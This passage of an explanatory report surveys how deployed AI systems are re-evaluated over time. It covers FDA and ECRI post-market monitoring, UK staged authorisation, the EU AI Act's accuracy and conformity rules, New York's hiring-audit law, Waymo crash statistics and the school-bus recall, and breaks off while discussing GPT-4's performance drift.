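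MDMA also argued that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may carry less risk and need no special monitoring, while models that keep learning during use might need it. A locked model is easier to investigate, since any change in its results must come from its surroundings or the way people use it. However, its performance can still drift, and the model cannot adapt when patients or equipment change.

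The American Hospital Association agreed that AI devices need measurement after deployment but wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it. Its most specific proposal was to add fields to the FDA's adverse event database, which sorts reports into broad categories such as malfunction, injury or death. The new fields would record the stability of the algorithm and differences between the training data and the patients a device now serves. The association also asked for monitoring that depends on risk, from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, with thresholds that would require further evaluation.

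Better reports would help investigators recognise that several incidents have a common cause. The reports would not show how often a device is wrong, because calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many times hospitals used the device. Hospital staff may struggle to fill in the new fields, since they rarely know what data the manufacturer used to train the device.

Each side would leave most of the monitoring to someone else or to systems that already exist. The hospitals have a practical reason, since many small and rural ones cannot afford to monitor AI and some have avoided using it as a result. But the association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support software, some of which hospitals build themselves. The American College of Surgeons similarly wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do the monitoring.

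Patients asked for measures that the other groups had mostly ignored. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights organisation, wrote that a device's errors can lead to extra appointments, extra tests and distress. A standard based only on sensitivity and specificity would not measure these harms. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted manufacturers to tell patients when they update a model.

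### The ECRI contract

The FDA then hired ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the project at a conference in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it develop a way to measure the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them.

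*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, looking for drift and for errors caused by poor integration with a hospital's other systems. ECRI will publish the results in independent evaluation reports and on public dashboards. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, a full year of results will not be available before March 2028.

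The basic design is still unclear. In November Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, and neither account lists the devices ECRI will study or the accuracy it will expect of them. The choice of hospitals could also bias the results. Those that volunteer will probably be better staffed and more interested in AI than average, so their devices may perform better than the same products elsewhere. Small hospitals have the greatest need for outside help but may find it harder than others to take part.

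Nothing in these accounts indicates that ECRI has enforcement power. Yesil describes the project as building infrastructure rather than "instant enforcement". If ECRI finds that a product has become unsafe, it can publish the result and inform the FDA, but only the agency could order the manufacturer to act.

Some stakeholders think the FDA's current powers are adequate for overseeing AI devices after deployment, but others disagree. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress gave the agency 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to identify any changes in the law it would need for this oversight. The FDA has meanwhile loosened some of its rules on decision-support software and wellness products. It has also considered exempting several types of radiology AI from review before sale, which would make monitoring after deployment more important.

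ECRI also runs a voluntary network through which hospitals and clinicians can report incidents involving AI. ECRI investigates these reports and shares its findings with whoever sent them. Incident reports can reveal rare failures that a year of measurement at a few hospitals would miss, but they lack error rates, which systematic measurement can supply.

Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a device fails. In practice, this means deciding who can override a device during treatment, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to use again.

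### Learner plates for new models

On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed an arrangement for medical AI similar to the one for learner drivers in Britain, who display a red L on their cars and drive under supervision until they pass a test. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had set up the commission as an independent adviser a year earlier. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people.

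Its main proposal is staged authorisation. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. The manufacturer would receive fuller authorisation only after the model had been shown to be safe and effective in real use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stage would take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and evidence collection.

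Staged authorisation would provide evidence from ordinary practice, which one-time acceptance tests lack. Early patients would face some extra risk, which supervision is meant to limit. The regulator would still have to decide in advance what performance is required for full authorisation, because hospitals that have come to depend on a product may side with its manufacturer even if the results are disappointing.

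The commission also wants devices to be monitored throughout their working life, with regular performance reports and a way for manufacturers to report deterioration and new risks. Like the FDA, it favours letting regulators authorise changes in advance. It found that AI models need timely updates to keep working safely, but that the current UK rules make such updates difficult.

Many AI products currently avoid independent review because their makers place them in Class I, the lowest risk category, and simply register them. The commission recommends a new classification system to deal with this. It also proposes a searchable public record of safety information. Under its proposals, the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law, so a bad result could have consequences beyond unfavourable publicity.

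None of this is law yet. The MHRA promised a separate cross-government response in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published with the recommendations, but at that point the government had agreed only to consider the proposals. Finding money and staff may be as difficult as passing legislation. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed. American hospitals had raised the same concern with the FDA.

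### Five prostate tools and a two-year trial

The NHS can already make its use of a product conditional on further evidence, without waiting for new device laws. On 23 October 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, published draft guidance on AI that helps radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) lists the five products: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate.

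News reports described the decision very differently. Healthcare Today presented it as a recommendation for NHS use, while Yesil (2026), in *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout*, described a two-year trial in place of full adoption. Both descriptions are partly right. NICE assessed the tools for "early use", which its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* reserves for products that have regulatory approval but need more evidence to support wider use. The NHS can use these products while researchers collect that evidence. Healthcare Today's statement that the recommendation follows a two-year evidence period is misleading because that period is still to come.

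The trial will apply a different standard from the earlier tests, and a tool could fall short of it even if it is as accurate as reported. Studies of past scans can show whether software marks the right areas, but not whether using it spares men unnecessary biopsies or shortens waiting times. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, also wants to know whether the tools reduce the diagnosis of slow-growing cancers that need no immediate treatment, and whether they work equally well for different groups of patients.

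Radiologists will continue to review every scan and the AI's results before anyone decides on a patient's care. This protects patients during the trial, but it means the results will not show how well the software would perform alone. If biopsies fall, the evaluators will need a comparison with similar hospitals that do not use the software, since the number could also fall because radiologists gain experience or referral rules change.

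## Laws that require accuracy without setting a number

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers systems as different as hiring tools, exam-marking software and medical devices. No single accuracy figure would suit them all, although the maker of a medical device can set a pass mark for one product with one purpose. The Act classes such systems as high-risk because their errors can harm people's health, safety or rights. It sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its requirements for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027.

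### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The central rule is *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that retrains on the people it helped to select could come to favour applicants who resemble them.

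The law sets no minimum accuracy but makes each provider publish an accuracy figure. The usefulness of that figure depends on the ground truth used to calculate it. For example, a provider of a hiring tool may measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, because employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. The tool could score 90% on that test partly by copying the recruiters' mistakes.

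The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces an explanatory passage that links the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". In principle, this standard changes over time, so a level that is acceptable in 2028 may not be in 2032 if rival tools have improved. But neither passage explains who decides that the state of the art has moved, or how quickly older products must catch up.

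### Standards that are late

Legislators left the details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose another method but then has to show that it meets those requirements.

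These standards are behind schedule. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law signed in July that amends the AI Act, cites their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, describes its guide to the assessments as practical support while companies wait for the standards. The finished standards will probably cover how to choose a metric, test a system and document the result, because a general standard can hardly set one accuracy figure for every use.

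Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could make the accuracy requirement more specific. Some of the Commission's own researchers urge caution. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications and found complaints about poorly documented data, developers who game the results, and one-time tests that ignore how people use a system. They deliberately collected critical papers, so their review cannot show how common these faults are. Still, providers would have a stronger reason to game a benchmark that had legal force.

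### What keeps an assessment current

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which is the Act's version of an acceptance test. An outside organisation called a notified body assesses some systems and issues a certificate, while providers assess the others themselves.

Under Article 44, certificates last at most five years for products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and four years for the other high-risk uses that the Act lists. The notified body can renew a certificate after a re-assessment, or suspend it if the system no longer meets the requirements.

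Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a provider must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification" to the system. Under Recital 128, changes that may require a new assessment include a new operating system or software architecture and any change in the system's intended purpose.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider decided on the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The fuller text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes. More generally, the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in that assessment. This has a similar effect to a US change control plan.

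None of these rules covers drift, where a system stays the same while the world around it changes. Drift is left to post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence about a product after it goes on sale. Article 72 requires providers to gather and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to check that the system still meets the requirements. Because the provider designs this monitoring and does most of it, outsiders are least likely to notice this kind of change.

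### One hiring system over four years

Suppose a company launches a program in January 2028 that ranks job applications. It tests the program on 2,000 applications, and the program agrees with a panel of recruiters on 1,760, so the company declares an accuracy of 88%. The company carries out the conformity assessment itself because hiring tools don't need a notified body, according to a summary of the rule by the compliance publisher The Art of Service.

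The company's documentation calls for retraining every six months and requires each new version to agree with the panel on at least 85% of applications. The table shows what happens next.

| Date | Event | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | The company retrains the program as planned, and the new version scores 89% | No |
| March 2030 | Applicants increasingly write with chatbots, and agreement falls to 74% | No |
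| June 2031 | The company adapts the program to choose which employees to dismiss | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| January 2032 | Four years have passed since the first assessment | No, because there is no certificate to expire |

The fall in March 2030 is the most serious problem in the table, but it triggers no new assessment. The company has to correct the system if its monitoring detects the fall, but it may not know about the fall if it stopped asking recruiters to check samples after the launch.

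The last row would be different for some biometric systems. The Omnibus notes that, among the uses the Act itself lists, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body. A provider of face-recognition software with a four-year certificate would need a re-assessment to renew it in 2032. The time limit on certificates is therefore a useful safeguard for a narrow group of products, but it does not protect job applicants.

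An employer that substantially modifies the system also takes on the provider's duties for the modified version. The Omnibus requires the original provider to tell the employer about known limitations and failures and to give it enough technical access to test the system.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The requirements for hiring tools and other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

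It also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. Providers still need a plan, but the Commission can no longer impose a binding template. Instead, it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to hiring tools. Legislators wanted to let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility makes sense for such varied systems, but it will make the results harder to compare.

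Older systems may be exempt from the requirements for much longer. A system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

If the company in the example had launched its program in November 2027, it could have sold the unchanged version to private employers indefinitely without meeting Article 15. The fall in accuracy to 74% would not end the exemption, because the design would be the same. Redesigning the program to restore its accuracy might end the exemption, so the company would have a reason not to do it.

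### How long experts think a result lasts

The AI Act's four- and five-year periods are upper limits. The experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed doubted that any fixed period is safe. Fourteen interviewees had technical jobs in industry, eight were researchers and only four were assessors. Most lived in Europe. The 25 interviews took place between August and November 2022, before chatbots were widely used and before the Act's text was final, so they cannot show how well the Act works.

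An audit manager said assessors cannot look at a system once and conclude that "it will stay fine the whole time". Another auditor, the head of an analytics department, said that often "all we can do is watch input data between two measuring points". A machine learning engineer could not think of "a single use case where the data basis would never change".

Brecker and colleagues conclude that assessors should set a separate validity period for each system, based on how fast its data and surroundings change and how much harm an error could do. They offer no formula, and their interviewees found the right interval hard to define. A fixed maximum fits this advice as long as assessors can set a shorter period. Without a maximum, a provider could keep arguing that its system is stable.

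Cost also affects how often companies check their systems. Interviewees reported that companies often have to re-assess the whole system after a new round of learning, since testing one part may miss effects elsewhere. Many companies therefore avoid systems that learn continuously, and some knowingly accept a decline in performance while a product remains profitable. Brecker and colleagues consider such a decline tolerable for a machine that sorts tomatoes by colour but unacceptable for hiring decisions.

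### Assessment that runs automatically

Automating the repeated checks is one way to reduce their cost. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, propose turning legal and industry requirements into measurable attributes that software can test repeatedly. They tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. The trial shows that the method can run on one system, but not that it would catch a failing product sooner than an ordinary audit.

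The European standards body ETSI has since developed the idea into a technical specification. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes the following steps:

1. The organisation lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system.
2. It translates them into metrics with thresholds.
3. Software collects measurements while the system is in use and compares them with the thresholds.
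4. A failed check changes the system's conformity status and calls for a correction, which the next round of measurements tests.

For the hiring program, the company might define "appropriate accuracy" as 85% agreement with recruiters on 200 new applications a month. Software could then have alerted the company in the spring of 2030. But recruiters would still have to read the 200 applications, and someone would still have to choose the 85%, which the software would apply even if it were too lenient.

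ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require this method, but expects future harmonised standards to demand continuous assessment. Other proposals combine automatic checks with expiry dates. *R-BED* (2026) proposes that every permission to deploy a system have a named authoriser and an end date, and that certain events trigger an earlier re-assessment. Its suggested intervals are illustrative and do not come from data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "live certification" for the leading AI developers, in which a material change leads to a warning or a downgrade until someone has reviewed the change. This would require agreement on which changes are material, and according to the paper, none exists yet.

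### New York's yearly audit

Brecker and colleagues also mention New York City's Local Law 144, which does set an interval for re-assessment. Enforced since July 2023, it bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use such a tool.

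The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the women's ratio is 24% divided by 30%, or 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law also does not require any test of accuracy. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, even though it would be useless for finding good employees.

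Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Many of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, so they did not necessarily break it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this definition, and outsiders usually cannot check.

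The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had reason to stop using their tool or decide that the law did not apply.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it ineffective. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, but rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they may not know an employer used. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three quarters of them.

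### Which rule is easier to evade

New York's precise requirement to post a recent audit online has been easy to avoid, mainly because employers decide whether it applies to them. When a tool is clearly covered, a violation is easy to prove by checking the website for the audit.

Hiring tools will be harder to exempt from the EU's law than from New York's. A provider can declare that a listed system is not high-risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as most programs that rank applicants do. The maximum fines are also far larger, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most large companies, compared with $1,500 per violation in New York.

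But a provider that accepts the EU's requirements can still meet them with weak evidence. It can choose an easy metric, declare a modest figure and achieve it every year. An authority that objected would have to show that the figure was not "appropriate", which will be difficult until there are standards or good benchmarks for comparison. The Act's requirements for hiring tools do not apply yet, so there is no enforcement record to test this concern against.

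A vague standard is therefore probably easier to meet on paper, but companies can more easily avoid a precise duty altogether when its scope is narrow. New York could improve its law by covering any tool that scores applicants and by inspecting employers without waiting for complaints. The EU could require providers of hiring tools to measure their declared accuracy again each year and publish the result. In the example, this would have revealed the fall to 74% even though the software had not changed.

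## Self-driving cars measured against human drivers

The worst failures of a driverless car are too rare to measure in a test of a few hundred cases, though an employer can check a hiring tool on that many applications. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Google's experimental self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. If they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would still have had an 87% chance of killing nobody over that distance.

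According to testimony from RAND, an American research organisation, a driving test like the one people take can show that a self-driving car has basic driving skills, but it cannot assess how safely the car will perform.

### How many miles are enough

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

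Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−nF) when F is tiny. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a car with death rate F would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/F

Under the rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/n per mile. Human drivers have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with that confidence that its rate is lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

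The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fairer test would allow for some deaths and compare the rates. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

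*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because the cars would cause about 99 deaths over that distance. It matters more for very safe cars. For a car with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is fewer than would be needed even if the car caused no deaths.

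Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before sale and that regulators should not take a "one-shot approach". They recommended rules designed from the start to be revised, using pilot studies and scheduled safety reviews.

### An update in the middle

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, receives new software, and then drives another 75 million without a death. Only 75 million of those 275 million miles tested the software now in use. On that evidence alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate.

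Combining the miles from the two periods brings the limit back to 1.09, but that limit applies only to the average of the two versions. If the old software was almost perfect, the new software could be far more dangerous than a human driver and still produce the same combined record. An evaluator needs other evidence that the update did no harm, such as regression tests in simulation, before combining the miles.

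In June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a harmful update should show up much sooner in the injury figures than in the death figures. Evaluators who rely on injury figures must assume that software that injures fewer people also kills fewer.

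### Waymo's record

Waymo's researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, chance strongly affects this figure, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, about 9 crashes, would be a reduction of roughly 85%. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury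 crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the description of each reported incident and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

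| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25–40% |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 19% | 11–32% |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 39% | 26–59% |
| Waymo hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
| Waymo hit from behind | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 15% | 6–40% |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

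The overall reduction is far too large to be due to chance, but the result for cyclists is consistent with anything from a large improvement to a rate more than three times the human rate. Waymo's own figures, which cover over five times the distance, show 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven only about half a million miles there and had two crashes.

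### Building the human comparator

Researchers calculate a human crash rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the government's estimate of miles driven in the same area. They then have to make the human and self-driving groups comparable.

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the data on human drivers. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' crashes.

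Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile driven, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

Waymo had to report almost any contact, while US drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. To allow for this, Waymo raises the human rate to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Its own cars' rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

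The unit of measurement can also change whether self-driving cars appear safer than human drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look worse than human drivers if compared with the first figure and better if compared with the second. The second comparison is correct because both figures count vehicles.

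Together, these choices make a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for under-reporting or for where Waymo drives within the area, and they included Oakland and other places around the city. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first figure but only 47% below the second. The 47% figure is rough because it mixes different years and definitions of injury.

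Human performance also changes, and Kalra and Paddock call it "a moving target". The US traffic death rate fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. The table applies the rule of three to the death rates for both years and to a hypothetical 2013 rate without alcohol, which was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes.

| Human comparator | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
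|---|---|---|
| US drivers in 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| US drivers in 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US drivers in 2013, excluding alcohol | about 0.64 | about 466 million |

A car that had driven 200 million miles without a death would pass the test against 1994 drivers but fail it against the other two groups. The last row is approximate because it excludes deaths involving drunk drivers but still includes the miles they drove.

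### Average drivers and careful drivers

Streetsblog USA (2026) responded to the IIHS study by calling the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than humans does not make a fleet "safe", because the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to measure how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are. It says researchers cannot easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does use a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. It uses a separate internal process to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. The point about missing data is fair, but this arrangement lets the company decide how safe its cars must be.

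Automated cars can also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used crash data from human Uber drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its San Francisco pilot. According to the paper, public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers still do not cover enough kinds of crash for a full comparison.

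Empty cars complicate the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Teoh and colleagues accept that this may be a real benefit to the public, but note that robotaxis could cancel out that benefit by adding traffic.

Britain has chosen a higher standard than the average human driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles with the aim of making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety overall. This standard excludes drunk and reckless drivers, and resembles the test that British courts already use for careless driving. The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road, assess them against the principles and publish regular reports. Regulators can suspend or withdraw an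 authorisation.

The British standard meets the main objection to using average drivers as the benchmark, but it will be hard to express as a crash rate, for the reason Waymo gives. Regulators may instead have to examine individual incidents and ask whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. That method can identify unacceptable behaviour but not how often it happens.

### What crash reports can measure

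Most American evidence on driverless cars comes from reports that companies must file with a regulator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such reports can be accurate but still a poor basis for comparing safety. Their paper is conceptual and does not estimate crash rates.

California's disengagement reports record how often companies' automated test cars hand control to a human driver or the driver takes over. A company that tests on quiet streets tends to report fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, even if its software is worse. The reports also left out simulations and tests on private roads, and California never intended them as a ranking.

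The other main source is the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required since 2021. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, so it asked for reports of minor incidents as well as serious ones. It did not require companies to report how far their cars had driven. Several reports can describe the same crash, and Teoh and colleagues found 977 separate incidents in the 1,692 records they began with.

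Their data show what would happen if someone treated the raw reports as a safety score. Each of the three rows below compares the same cars, over the same 50 million miles, with the human rate of 4.06.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those that people would or might report to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
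| Only those that people would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is misleading because it compares scratches and light bumps with crashes serious enough for a police report. In June 2025, NHTSA raised its reporting threshold to a level closer to the one police use. A chart of raw reports from before and after that change could show a fall in crashes even if the cars had not improved.

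Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators first state the claim they want to test, then specify which events count, over what distance, under which conditions and compared with whom. They point out that the company with the best data has an interest in the result. IIHS could check Waymo's record because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues could not check its rivals' records in the same way, and they recommend that the government require every company to report mileage by month and place. They also consider their own method unsustainable as fleets grow, because it requires three people to read every description.

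*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If intersection crashes fall faster than crashes in general, they make up a smaller share of the total. The results agree with Waymo's findings on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, this mix cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

### School buses

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation that October, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

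St-Pierre (2026) notes in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles and schools in Atlanta reported six. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would therefore have missed these violations.

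The defect could cause a car to slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it while the lights were still flashing, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

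The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the repair was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. The query replaces the earlier investigation, and NHTSA will also use it to look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

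NHTSA's statement shows that the update did not eliminate the problem. We can't conclude that it made the cars worse, because the period after the update was much longer than the few months of the school year before it, and Waymo's mileage was growing quickly. The lack of citations is weak evidence of improvement, because someone has to record the violation and the police have to act on it, and schools close for the summer.

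To measure the failure rate, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. By the rule of three, if the cars stopped correctly for 3,000 buses in a row, NHTSA could be 95% confident that they fail less than once in 1,000 encounters. Waymo could also stage these encounters on a test track before each software release. A fixed test suits this problem because the duty to stop for a school bus does not depend on how well other people drive.

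## Chatbots that changed after release

When Waymo updates its cars, it knows which software drove which miles. A business that uses another company's language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often lacks this information. Suppliers usually host these models on their own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. Four parts of a hosted product can change without the customer doing anything:

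- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training
- the instructions and settings that the supplier attaches to each request, such as how long the model should reason before answering
- the routing, which determines which model or server handles a request
- the serving software, which runs the model and turns its calculations into text

Suppose an insurer tests a model on 500 emails in January, finds that it sorts 96% of them correctly, and starts using it. By June, the vendor may have changed the model but kept its name, so the January result may no longer apply.

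### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then the leading model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. In their best-known test, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

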